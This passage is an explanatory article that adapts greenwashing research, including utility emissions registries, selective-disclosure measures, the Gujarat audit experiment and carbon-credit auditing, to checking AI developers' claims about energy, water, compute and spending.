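# Checking AI developers' public-benefit claims against their use of energy, water, compute and money: lessons from greenwashing research

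## What is a public-benefit claim, and what conduct can it be checked against?

A public-benefit claim is a public statement by a company that its conduct or products serve people other than its owners and customers. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) make many such claims. The cloud companies (mainly Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta), which own very large data centres, have promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions and restore water to nature. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, say their whole purpose is to benefit humanity.

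Outsiders see little of what happens inside AI companies, but they can see some of the resources the companies use. A data centre needs a grid connection, a water supply, chips and a great deal of money, and utilities, suppliers, regulators or investors hold records of each. Resource conduct is a company's measurable use of energy, water, computing power ("compute") and money. Environmental researchers have long compared companies' statements with this kind of conduct, because they study firms whose green advertising does not match their pollution.

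### Five kinds of claim

How far a claim can be checked depends heavily on its form. In January 2020 Microsoft said that by 2030 it would be "carbon negative", removing more carbon from the air than it emits. A dated target like this names a quantity and a year, so that year's emissions data can contradict it. Until then, outsiders have only the trend, and a bad trend makes the target harder to reach but doesn't mean the company has missed it. Thomas Lyon, an economist at the University of Michigan, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that with net-zero plans dated 2050 there is "no possible way to document" whether a firm will deliver. (Net zero means cutting emissions as far as possible and removing the rest.) According to the Erb Institute's *Are companies' ESG and net zero commitments a form of greenwashing?*, Lyon and two co-authors use the term "futurewashing" for this problem of firms pledging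 future action that may never arrive. The objection is weaker against a 2030 date. Power plants and data centres take years to build, so what a company has already ordered limits what it can still achieve.

A claim about resource use per unit of service can be false when it is made. Google said in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. Checking this would require metered electricity use and the number of prompts, but Google holds both numbers. Even a correct figure does not establish total use. If the energy per prompt halves while the number of prompts grows fourfold, the electricity used for prompts doubles.

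Companies also promise to set a resource aside. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI far more capable than people. In principle this is the easiest sort of claim to disprove, since the share either reached a fifth or fell short, but only if the company has defined the total, the period and the work that counts towards the share. The usage records are also internal.

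Forecasts of benefits are much harder to check. Google and the Boston Consulting Group said in 2023 that AI had the potential to help cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030. Google's own electricity use could not contradict this, because the forecast concerns other people's emissions. Testing it requires a counterfactual baseline, meaning an estimate of what would have happened without the product or project. Even a good baseline might not show whether the forecast was right, because the potential may have existed even if the cuts never come. Resource data can show what AI itself emits, which counts against any cuts it helps to make.

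A company can also state a public benefit in its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns to shareholders. Its charter gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Almost any pattern of spending is compatible with this purpose, because whether another giant data centre serves it depends on beliefs about AI that measurements of resource use don't capture. An outsider can at least check the legal form, though a company can give it up. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot about how 'AI washing' became*, describes a maker of sustainable shoes that announced a turn to AI in April 2026, saw its share price rise by 600%, and planned to drop its status as a public benefit corporation.

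If someone releases the data, outsiders can check a per-unit figure or an allocation promise against measurements now, and a dated target once the date arrives. No resource measurement could contradict a mission or a forecast of merely potential benefits. Outsiders can still test narrower statements that a company makes to support its mission or forecast, such as a budget for safety research or a figure for emissions already avoided.

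### What counts as greenwashing

Greenwashing is, roughly, communication that makes a company's environmental conduct look better than it is. Academic definitions are more specific and disagree on points that matter for judging AI developers.

Delmas and Burbano (2011), in *The Drivers of Greenwashing*, define greenwashing as the combination of poor environmental performance and positive communication about that performance. They sort firms by whether their performance is good or poor and whether they are vocal or silent about it, and the vocal poor performers are the greenwashers. A firm can become one in two ways. A silent polluter can start to promote its environmental record, or a vocal firm with a good record can let its performance decline. The second path could apply to the cloud companies, which made most of their climate promises before the boom in building data centres for AI.

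The same article distinguishes firm-level from product-level greenwashing. In a firm-level example, General Electric advertised its environmental work in the "Ecomagination" campaign while lobbying against new clean air requirements. In a product-level example, LG Electronics sold ten refrigerator models under an energy-efficiency label whose standard they did not meet. For AI developers, a net-zero target is a firm-level claim and a figure for energy use per prompt is a product-level claim, and either can be sound when the other is not.

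Lyon and Montgomery (2015), in *The Means and End of Greenwash*, object that the grid assumes someone can add up a firm's whole environmental performance and call the sum good or bad. This is a fair objection in the case of a company that buys a great deal of wind power and also draws more from gas plants every year. They instead define greenwash as any communication that misleads people into overly positive beliefs about an organisation's environmental performance, practices or products. This definition covers vague wording and pictures, such as Shell's image of flowers sprouting from a smokestack. It also covers what organisation theorists call symbolic management, where a firm makes promises and does not act on them.

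#### True but selective statements

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwash as selective disclosure, in which a firm publishes favourable facts and withholds damaging ones. By this definition, a true statement can be greenwash. One of their examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which cited its advanced wastewater treatment as a sign of environmental progress. Only 3 of its 26 ships had the systems, and those ships sailed in Alaska, where the law was strictest.

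Their other case is closer to how AI companies report. A voluntary US government programme let electric utilities choose whether to report emissions for the whole company or only for particular projects. Between 1995 and 2003, participating utilities reported reductions while their actual emissions rose. Utilities outside the programme cut their emissions over the same years. The participants broke no rules, and the numbers they reported could all have been true.

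Lyon later decided that this definition was too narrow. In the 2015 article, he and Montgomery argue that it covers only hard, verifiable information and so misses vague claims and imagery. They kept selective disclosure as one mechanism on a longer list.

#### Intent

The other dispute is about whether a company must intend to mislead for its conduct to count as greenwashing. Bowen (2014) observes in *After greenwashing* that academic use of the word had narrowed towards deliberate acts. Michael Lenox, a strategy professor quoted in the Darden School of Business' *Greenwashing in the eye of the beholder*, holds that "intent is central" and very hard to prove. Lyon and Montgomery argue that intent is not required, because people may infer too much from even a carefully limited statement. The *CSSN Working Paper 2021 on Assessing Greenwashing* (2021) likewise covers misleading communication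 whether intentional or not.

Koch and Denner (2025) collected 646 definitions of greenwashing from 332 journal articles and found that 11.1% mention intent, 26.6% mention the selective presentation of good news, and 38.9% describe a gap between claims and practice. Most of the definitions that don't mention intent leave open whether it is required. Koch and Denner's own synthesized definition requires a discrepancy between communication and practice that arises through false, vague, irrelevant or selective information, and does not mention motive.

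Definitions of greenwashing that do not require intent are more useful for outside checks. Electricity records can show a gap between what a company said and what it did, but not what its managers were thinking, so a test that required proof of motive would clear nearly every company. However, a finding of greenwashing in this broad sense is a weaker accusation than it sounds, because it does not establish that anyone lied.

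Greenhushing means saying little about environmental conduct to avoid being challenged on it. A company that publishes no energy figures, for example, cannot be caught publishing misleading ones. Lyon and Maxwell's economic model, in which activists punish firms they catch disclosing selectively, partly predicts this behavior. In the model, more pressure deters greenwash but also leads some firms to disclose less.

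### AI washing is something else

The similar-sounding term "AI washing" refers to a different fault. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) defines it as exaggerating, misrepresenting or falsely claiming AI capabilities to gain money or reputation. A firm might relabel a simple rule-based program as "AI-powered", or advertise a service as fully autonomous when people do part of the work. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, had agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over statements that they used AI in ways that they did not (SEC, 2024). They neither admitted nor denied the findings. *AI-washing* (2025), a study of consumers' moral judgments, also includes companies that deny using AI when they do.

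In these cases the question is what is inside the product. Electricity and water records would rarely help to answer it, and nobody doubts that the large AI developers use AI. The boundary is less clear when "AI washing" is defined more broadly. Dhanorkar uses the term for overselling the benefits of AI while glossing over its risks, which would cover many forecasts of public benefit. Elsayed's list includes ethics pledges that have no policy or audit behind them. When such a pledge concerns the dangers of AI, it is closer to safetywashing, the counterpart of greenwashing for claims about AI safety.

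### How companies count emissions and water

Corporate emissions figures follow the standards of the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, which sort emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's own sources, such as a data centre's backup diesel generators or on-site gas turbines. Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, mostly electricity. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, including the making of chips and of the steel and concrete in new buildings. A company that says it has cut "operational" emissions usually means Scopes 1 and 2, which leave out most of the emissions from a construction boom.

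There are two ways to calculate Scope 2 emissions. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid that supplied the power. The market-based method uses the power contracts and certificates that the company bought. A renewable energy certificate is proof that one megawatt-hour of renewable power was generated, and its owner can sell it separately from the power. Suppose a data centre uses 100,000 megawatt-hours in a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. If the company then buys 100,000 certificates from wind farms elsewhere, its market-based emissions fall to zero, although the data centre still draws the same power from the same grid.

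The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Guidance* (2015) sets eight quality criteria for the contracts that companies may count in this way, and asks companies in markets where such contracts exist to report both totals. The Carbon Offset Guide's *Green Power Purchasing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* advises companies to use the location-based method alone, because the market-based one lets a financial transaction lower reported emissions without changing the physical use of energy. This goes a little far, because the location-based figure gives almost no credit to a company whose long contract lets a developer afford to build a new wind farm. Buying spare certificates from an old wind farm does not help build a new one in this way, yet both purchases can produce the same market-based total of zero.

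Yearly matching also ignores when a company uses power. A data centre that runs all night can match its yearly consumption with solar certificates, although other plants supply it after dark. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* that the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour. The GHG Protocol is also revising its Scope 2 rules. It planned a second consultation for late 2026 and expected to publish the new standard in 2027, according to Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026). Until then, "100% renewable" can accurately describe a company's yearly purchases without accurately describing its power supply.

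A company's water withdrawal is the amount it takes from a source, and its consumption is the part it does not return. Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water. If such a site withdraws 100 million litres, evaporates 80 million and sends the rest to the sewer, it consumes 80 million litres. A company could accurately report either figure, so a comparison between two companies means little unless the reader knows which one each company used.

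Companies often hire an outside reviewer to give an opinion on these figures, a service called assurance. In limited assurance, the reviewer mainly questions staff and checks that the numbers look plausible, then reports finding nothing to suggest a material error. In reasonable assurance, the reviewer gathers more evidence, including by testing the underlying records, and affirms that the figures are fairly stated. Either way, the opinion normally covers selected figures, not the marketing slogans based on them.

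### Owners and tenants

These accounts work best for a company that owns its data centres. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta own many of theirs and lease others, and they publish yearly environmental figures. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented capacity. OpenAI began on Microsoft's machines and later added suppliers such as Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google. Both have since announced data-centre projects of their own with partners.

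A developer's electricity use is harder to check when it rents its servers. Emissions from the electricity that runs a rented server generally count in the owner's Scope 1 or 2 and in the tenant's Scope 3, the part that depends most on estimates and supplier data. The owner's report combines the tenant's use with that of every other customer. Microsoft's annual electricity total, for example, includes the training of OpenAI's models along with office software, games and the websites of thousands of other firms. Unless one of the two companies publishes the split, outsiders cannot tell from the annual reports how much of that electricity OpenAI's work required.

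## How do researchers measure the gap between what companies say and what they do?

### Comparing a claim with a second record

The most direct method compares two records of the same conduct, one that a company published to improve its reputation and one that it had to keep for some other reason. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) did this for US electric utilities, comparing the cuts they reported to the Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry with their actual emissions. It found that the registry's members reported reductions while their emissions rose.

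Companies reporting to the registry largely decided how to calculate their emissions cuts. A utility could report on the whole firm or on single projects, and in either case it chose what to include. It could measure its cuts against a past year or a hypothetical baseline, and count cuts in total emissions or in emissions per unit of output. Suppose a utility replaces an old boiler, which saves 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and opens a gas plant that emits 500,000 tonnes a year. It could report the boiler as a project and claim a cut of 200,000 tonnes, even though its total emissions rose by 300,000.

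To measure utilities' actual emissions, Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, used a form that utilities file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which lists the fuel each one burned. A company officer and an outside accountant must both certify the form, and false entries can bring significant penalties. Because no utility could yet capture carbon dioxide at a workable cost, Kim and Lyon could calculate emissions from the amount and type of fuel. They preferred this to readings from smokestack monitors because the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had reported that the monitors could overstate emissions by 10 to 30%.

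The researchers then subtracted each utility's actual cut from its reported cut and divided the result by the reported cut. A utility that reported a cut of 100,000 tonnes and achieved 60,000 has a gap of 40%. One that reported the same cut but achieved 130,000 has a gap of minus 30%, because it cut more than it reported.

Among 54 utilities from 1995 to 2003, the median gap was only 5.5%, and the most common values were close to zero. Many utilities overstated their cuts and many others understated them. By this measure, the typical member looks better than the registry's combined total does. A few large companies can dominate a total, but dividing each company's gap by its own reported cut prevents that. The 2014 paper covered only direct cuts at plants the utilities owned, so it did not test claims about planted trees or customers' energy savings.

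Comparing members with non-members also has a weakness. It cannot show that joining made a utility pollute more, because members tended to be large firms under strong regulatory pressure before they joined. The comparison does show that membership was not a sign of better conduct. Joining had no significant effect on how a utility's carbon intensity changed over time.

Growing utilities were more likely to overstate their cuts. Kim and Lyon attribute this to growing companies' need for permits, which a green reputation helps them get. Outside scrutiny weakened the effect. In a state with average membership of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, growth had a little over a third of the effect it had in a state with no members. Companies building data centres quickly also need permits, which is a reason to check their claims more closely, although findings from one regulated industry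 two decades ago are weak evidence about another.

### Weighing what a company leaves out

Most companies cause several kinds of environmental damage and publish figures for only some of them. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured whether the published figures are the ones that matter. They covered 4,750 listed companies with headquarters in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007. (Yanhua Zhou was a co-author of the version published in 2016.)

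The data came from Trucost, a firm that sells environmental estimates to investors. Trucost splits each company's revenue among 464 industries, then uses pollution registries and economic models to estimate how much of each pollutant and resource that revenue would normally involve. It multiplies each quantity by the estimated damage per unit, such as $31 per tonne of greenhouse gas. It then checks which of these quantities the company publishes as a worldwide figure.

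Selective disclosure is the absolute disclosure ratio minus the weighted disclosure ratio. The absolute ratio is the share of relevant items that the company publishes, and the weighted ratio is the share of the estimated damage that those items account for. Suppose four items account for 70, 20, 5 and 5% of a company's damage, and the company publishes all but the largest. It has disclosed 75% of the items but only 30% of the damage, so the gap is 45 points. If it had published only the largest item, it would have disclosed 25% of the items and 70% of the damage, and the gap would be minus 45 points.

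The average gap was minus 10 points, so the typical company leaned slightly towards publishing its more damaging items. The gap was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation of additional damage a company did, and this pattern was stronger in countries with many environmental groups and strong civil liberties. Marquis and Toffel conclude that scrutiny discourages selective reporting. The pattern may also arise because heavy polluters often do most of their damage through greenhouse gases, which many companies report anyway. They controlled for industry, which partly addresses this problem. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) suggests that reporting programmes could use such findings to tailor their requirements to the companies whose reports are most likely to be symbolic.

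The measure gives a company that publishes nothing the same gap as one that publishes everything, zero, because the company that publishes nothing scores zero on both ratios. Leaving out companies that publish nothing barely changed the results, but anyone scoring a single company has to deal with this problem. The weights also come from industry averages, so they will be wrong for a company that is unusually clean or dirty for its industry. For an AI developer that publishes the energy used by a text prompt but nothing about training, it would be hard to estimate the weight of the missing items.

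Other researchers question whether poor performers mainly hide bad news. In *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, Kim and Cheng (2024) studied US listed firms and found support for a different explanation, that disclosure depends on whether the information is financially material, meaning important enough to affect investors' decisions.

### Why scrutiny can produce silence

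Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash under threat of audit offers a reason why heavy polluters might be more candid than companies with better reputations. In the model, a company has two activities, and each turns out either well or badly for the environment. The company may or may not know the outcome of each, and it can publish or withhold what it knows but cannot lie. If it announces one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. An activist who finds a hidden failure starts a campaign that costs the company money.

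Suppose the selective boast is worth 10 to the company and a campaign would cost it 40. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected cost is 4, so the company still gains by boasting. At 40%, the expected cost is 16, which is more than the boast is worth. The break-even chance is 25%, where the expected cost is 10. Above that, a company that knows of one success and one failure stops boasting.

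A company with one success and one failure may still publish neither result, which leaves the activist with nothing to punish. Whether this is better than publishing both depends on how investors interpret the silence. Suppose each success adds 10 to the company's value and each failure adds nothing, so that publishing both results gives a value of 10. Investors expect the company to succeed 80% of the time and think there is a 50% chance that it knows any given outcome. If it says nothing, they mostly assume that it doesn't know yet. The model then puts its value at about 12.7, so it stays silent. If investors expect a company to succeed only 30% of the time, silence gives a value of about 4.4, and the company does better to publish both results.

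More pressure therefore makes companies with poor reputations more open and can cause companies with good ones to "clam up". This changes if investors are confident that the company has the information. If the chance that the first company knows each outcome is 95%, its silence is worth only about 8.9, and it publishes. For this reason, Lyon and Maxwell favour policies that push firms to adopt environmental management systems, internal procedures that include measuring a firm's impact. Companies have a motive to avoid these systems, because investors are more likely to believe that a company is silent for lack of information if it doesn't measure its impact. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study by Magali Delmas (2000), which found that many US firms declined to adopt ISO 14001, a well-known standard for such systems, to limit public access to internal information.

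A company that runs its own data centres gets an electricity bill for each site, so it can't credibly claim not to know how much power they use. Under the model, outsiders should therefore take its silence as a bad sign. A developer that rents servers can more plausibly say that it lacks the figures.

To punish selective disclosure, someone has to investigate when a company makes its positive claims. If a failure comes to light years later, outsiders learn that something went wrong but not whether the company knew about it at the time.

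Lyon and Maxwell did not test the model on their own data, but it fits some earlier findings. After the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, the major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to the environment in their annual reports. The model might also explain why some studies find that dirtier firms disclose more and others find that cleaner firms do. A clean firm has more good news to publish, but it is also more likely to go quiet when its record is mixed. The length of a company's environmental report is therefore poor evidence of its conduct.

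### Greenhushing and brownwashing

Greenhushing is hard to measure because the company makes no claim that researchers can compare with its conduct. The closest case in this research is the utilities that stayed out of the registry. They cut their emissions and claimed no credit through the programme, which Kim and Lyon treat as a form of understatement. But a utility could have stayed out for other reasons, such as the paperwork. Kim and Lyon found in their 2011 study that pressure from environmental groups made utilities less likely to join. This pressure may have prevented misleading reports or truthful ones, and the data fit both explanations.

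The evidence is better for brownwashing, Kim and Lyon's term for reporting less environmental progress than a company has made. They found it among registry members, whose reported cuts could be compared with their fuel records. Companies probably did this because investors dislike green spending. Kim and Lyon cite one study in which share prices fell by 0.95% on average when companies announced voluntary emissions cuts, and another that found a fall of about 1%. Utilities in states that had deregulated electricity, where regulators no longer shielded them from investor pressure, were more likely to understate their cuts, especially when their profits were low.

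A legal duty to report stops the companies it covers from staying silent. From 2010, the US government required facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to report their emissions, and it published the data. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, found that power plants under the rule cut their emission rates by 7%. Emissions at some small exempt plants rose by at least 25%, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021). This suggests that some owners moved generation to plants that did not have to report. A check on an AI developer would have the same weakness if it covered the data centres the company owns but not those it leases.

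### Scoring the wording of promises

All of these comparisons need an outcome to check a claim against, but many claims now concern the future. *No End in Sight?*, a 2023 review by Montgomery, Lyon and Barg, traces how greenwashing and research on it have changed. According to the Erb Institute's summary, greenwashing began with advertising and packaging aimed at consumers. Researchers then turned to how companies manage pressure groups and certification schemes, and the latest phase is the "futurewashing" of net-zero pledges. The review describes greenwashing as "more virulent than ever", although Lyon and Montgomery had foreseen an end to corporate greenwashing in 2015.

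When there is no outcome yet, researchers can grade the promise itself. An early, crude method was a checklist. In 2007 TerraChoice, an environmental marketing firm, examined 1,018 products in North American shops and concluded that all but one made green claims that were false or risked misleading buyers. A larger follow-up in 2009 faulted 98% of products. But the checklist counts vagueness, missing proof and narrow focus as faults, so these figures are weak evidence of how many claims were false.

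Software can now do the grading on a much larger scale. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, adapted a language model called ClimateBERT to analyze 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large firms in rich countries. According to *Climate-Eval* (2025), a set of standard tests for this kind of software, such models classify passages by whether they state a planned or ongoing climate action and whether the commitment is specific. "We aim to lead the low-carbon transition" is vague, while "we will cut Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 40% from 2019 levels by 2030" is specific. The "cheap talk" score is the share of a company's commitments that are vague, so a company with 30 vague commitments out of 40 scores 75%.

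*How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives* (2022), an earlier version of the study, reported that companies with more cheap talk tended to have faster growth in emissions and more negative news coverage. Cheap talk was lower where climate initiatives engaged with companies directly, but voluntary disclosure frameworks did not prevent it. These correlations across thousands of reports are a reason to look more closely at a company that makes vague promises, but they do not show that any particular promise is empty.

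The scores also don't measure whether a specific promise is true. Microsoft's pledge to be carbon negative by 2030 would count as specific whatever happens to its emissions. Specific wording is linked to factors other than sincerity as well. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), which used large language models to compare company statements with emissions, found that heavier emitters were more likely to make formal climate commitments and that larger firms worded theirs more precisely. The cloud companies are all large, so they could be expected to score well for that reason alone.

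*Measuring climate credibility?* (2026), a study of climate talk and corporate debt, separately measures how much climate language managers use on earnings calls, how emissions change, and how the two combine, such as a lot of talk with rising emissions. The combination can still mislead, because a company can lower its reported emissions by selling a factory, and managers may mention climate only because investors already see it as a risk. The study does not assume that more talk means a better company, because there is no evidence that using climate words costs a company anything.

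Researchers could use the same approach to sort AI developers' safety promises into vague and specific ones, but they would first have to label examples, because the existing tools were trained on climate texts.

### Applying the methods to an AI developer

These studies follow the same sequence of steps, which an outsider could apply to an AI developer. Suppose a developer says it has cut its data centres' water use by 20%.

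1. **Turn the claim into a quantity.** The 20% could refer to withdrawal or consumption, to total use or use per unit of computing, and to all sites or only those the company owns. It could also be measured against last year or against a forecast. If the company doesn't say, the checker should test each reasonable reading and record that the claim was vague.

2. **Find a record that the company kept for another purpose.** For the electric utilities this was the fuel return. For a data centre it might be the local water supplier's billing data. A record is more useful if someone faces a penalty for getting it wrong.

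3. **Make the two records cover the same thing.** If the supplier's data covers three sites, the checker should compare it with the company's figures for those three. This may leave much of the claim untested, as when Kim and Lyon set aside indirect cuts.

4. **Estimate the weight of what is missing.** The developer might publish the water that evaporates on its own sites and omit the water used by the power plants that supply them. A rough estimate of the missing share matters more than the number of figures published.

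5. **Choose a comparison.** Marquis and Toffel could look for patterns across 4,750 companies, but there are only a handful of large AI developers. The practical comparisons are with the same company's earlier years and with its few rivals, and a company that is growing fast needs both total and per-unit figures.

6. **Report the direction of the gap and the margin of error.** If the supplier's data could be wrong by 20%, a gap of 10% isn't a finding. A company may also turn out to have understated its progress. One that publishes no water figure belongs in a separate category, because counting its gap as zero would reward it for saying nothing.

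## When do third-party checks find the truth?

Few readers have the time or records to make this comparison, so companies hire outside reviewers and cite their approval. That approval is evidence for a claim only if the reviewer would probably have withheld it if the claim were false. The best test of whether reviewers withhold approval from false claims comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

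In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose its auditor and paid for the audit. The auditor visited three times a year to sample the wastewater and chimney gases, then sent the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors often reported readings they had not taken.

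Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly placed about half of them under a new arrangement for 2009 and 2010. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever the result.
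- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In 2010, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The engineers also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old arrangement. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, including 73% at between 75 and 100% of it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit and 19% were at between 75 and 100% of it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

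Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. This suggests that the false reports resulted more from the incentives than from the choice of firms.

By a rough calculation, the change raised the share of clean audit results that were correct from about 66% to about 92%. Under the old arrangement, the auditors reported about 85% of readings within the limits, while the engineers found about 56%. Someone who assumed without any audit that a reading was within the limits would therefore have been right about 56% of the time, so a clean result added little. Under the new arrangement, the auditors reported 67% and the engineers found 62%. The calculation assumes that every reading truly within the limits also passed the audit.

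About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as a 28% reduction. (J-PAL is the research network to which the four economists belong.) Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because truthful reports threatened mainly the worst polluters. The regulator imposed its harshest sanctions, such as disconnection from the electricity supply, in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over a limit, compared with over 70% where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. The average reduction also depends on a few very high readings in the comparison group. It shrinks to about 0.11 standard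 deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings, although they had reason to think those readings were real.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Auditors' reported pollution levels jumped when accuracy pay began in 2010, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers had no comparison group without it. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-measurement, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers, and even with re-measurement, auditors known for leniency would still win clients unless they were assigned at random. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

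The reform also did not reach every plant. In both groups, about 30% of the plants filed no audit in a typical year, and the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were among them.

### Carbon credits and the auditors who approve them

The carbon credit market uses the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the air or removed from it, and companies with net-zero targets can buy credits to offset their remaining emissions. The project's developer chooses and pays an auditor approved by a registry, and the registry then issues the credits. The largest registry is Verra. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), market participants cite these audits as evidence of integrity.

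In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, an editorial in *Science*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue that audits cannot be relied on to verify carbon credits. Project developers, registries, auditors and buyers all gain when more credits are issued. Auditors also tend to read unclear evidence in a client's favour without noticing, and much of the evidence in carbon projects is unclear. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles says she counted more than 100 judgements by auditors in a single audit.

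Giles and Coglianese also looked at 95 Verra projects that earlier work had found to be heavily over-credited. Of the 33 auditors then active with Verra, 21 had taken part in at least one of the 305 audits of these projects. In replies reprinted in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, they say this shows that the problem goes beyond a few bad firms. Verra responds in *Beyond the Headlines* that four auditors handled most of the flawed approvals and that these projects are less than 4% of its total. Both counts can be right, but neither gives an auditor's failure rate, which would require a random sample that includes sound projects as well as bad ones. Stronger evidence that client-paid auditors favour their clients comes from experimental work in Gujarat.

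Verra also replies that the cookstove projects on the list involved alleged fraud by a developer, that it suspended four auditors after problems with 37 rice-growing projects, and that it began to score auditors' performance in 2024. On payment, it points out that the party seeking approval pays for audits in almost every industry, and asks, "Who else would?" But a client can pay for a check without choosing who does it. J-PAL reports that from 2015 Gujarat assigned auditors to plants at random by computer, while the plants paid a fixed fee. It reports no test of whether this statewide scheme works as well as the experiment did. Verra's reasonable objection that carbon projects vary too much for a standard price applies to a flat fee, not to letting someone else pick the auditor.

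REDD-Monitor also reports a different defence from the auditors' trade association, which said that auditors judge whether a project followed the registry's rules, while the organisation that runs the programme is responsible for the credits themselves. Forest projects show how much this limits what an approval means.

A forest project earns credits for trees that would have been cut down without it, so the number of credits depends on a counterfactual baseline. Suppose a project protects 10,000 hectares. The developer picks a reference area beside a new road, where 5% of the forest is lost each year, and predicts that the project area would lose 500 hectares a year without protection. It loses 60, so the project earns credits for 440. But the protected forest is remote, and an equal area of similar unprotected forest loses only 100 hectares a year. The project has saved 40 hectares and earned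 eleven times as many credits as it should have. An auditor with good satellite images could still correctly confirm the 60-hectare loss and that the rules allowed the developer's choice of reference area.

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023), West and colleagues tested the baselines of 18 projects by comparing the projects with unprotected areas whose earlier forest loss followed a similar path. The projects expected to earn up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the comparison supported 5.5 million, or about 6%. By November 2021 the projects had issued 62 million.

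Verra calls this study discredited. The rebuttal *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023) objects that West and colleagues compared their results with the developers' early forecasts, which usually exceed the credits that projects end up with. It also says that they used the wrong deforestation figures and so understated the benefits by 18 to 35%. These are serious objections to the 6%, but most of the gap remains. If the study missed 35% of the true benefit, the 5.5 million would become about 8.5 million, or 14% of the credits issued.

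Later studies found similar shortfalls. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries and estimated that 13.2% of the tradable credits had support and that 19% of the projects met their reported targets. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2025) combined six evaluations of 44 projects and found that the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence justified. It links the excess to developers' choice of comparison areas and models. Although the number of credits was unreliable, most of the projects did protect forest. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* puts the share at four in five and adds that nine large projects accounted for much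 of the excess.

Verra's new forest method, VM0048, dates from 2023. No project had finished registering under it when Verra replied to its critics, so nobody could yet say whether it had fixed the problem. The Cambridge team considers assessment by people with no stake in it necessary but not enough. It also wants checks after the event, because deforestation forecasts can look reasonable until the years they cover have passed.

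### Does assurance improve company reports?

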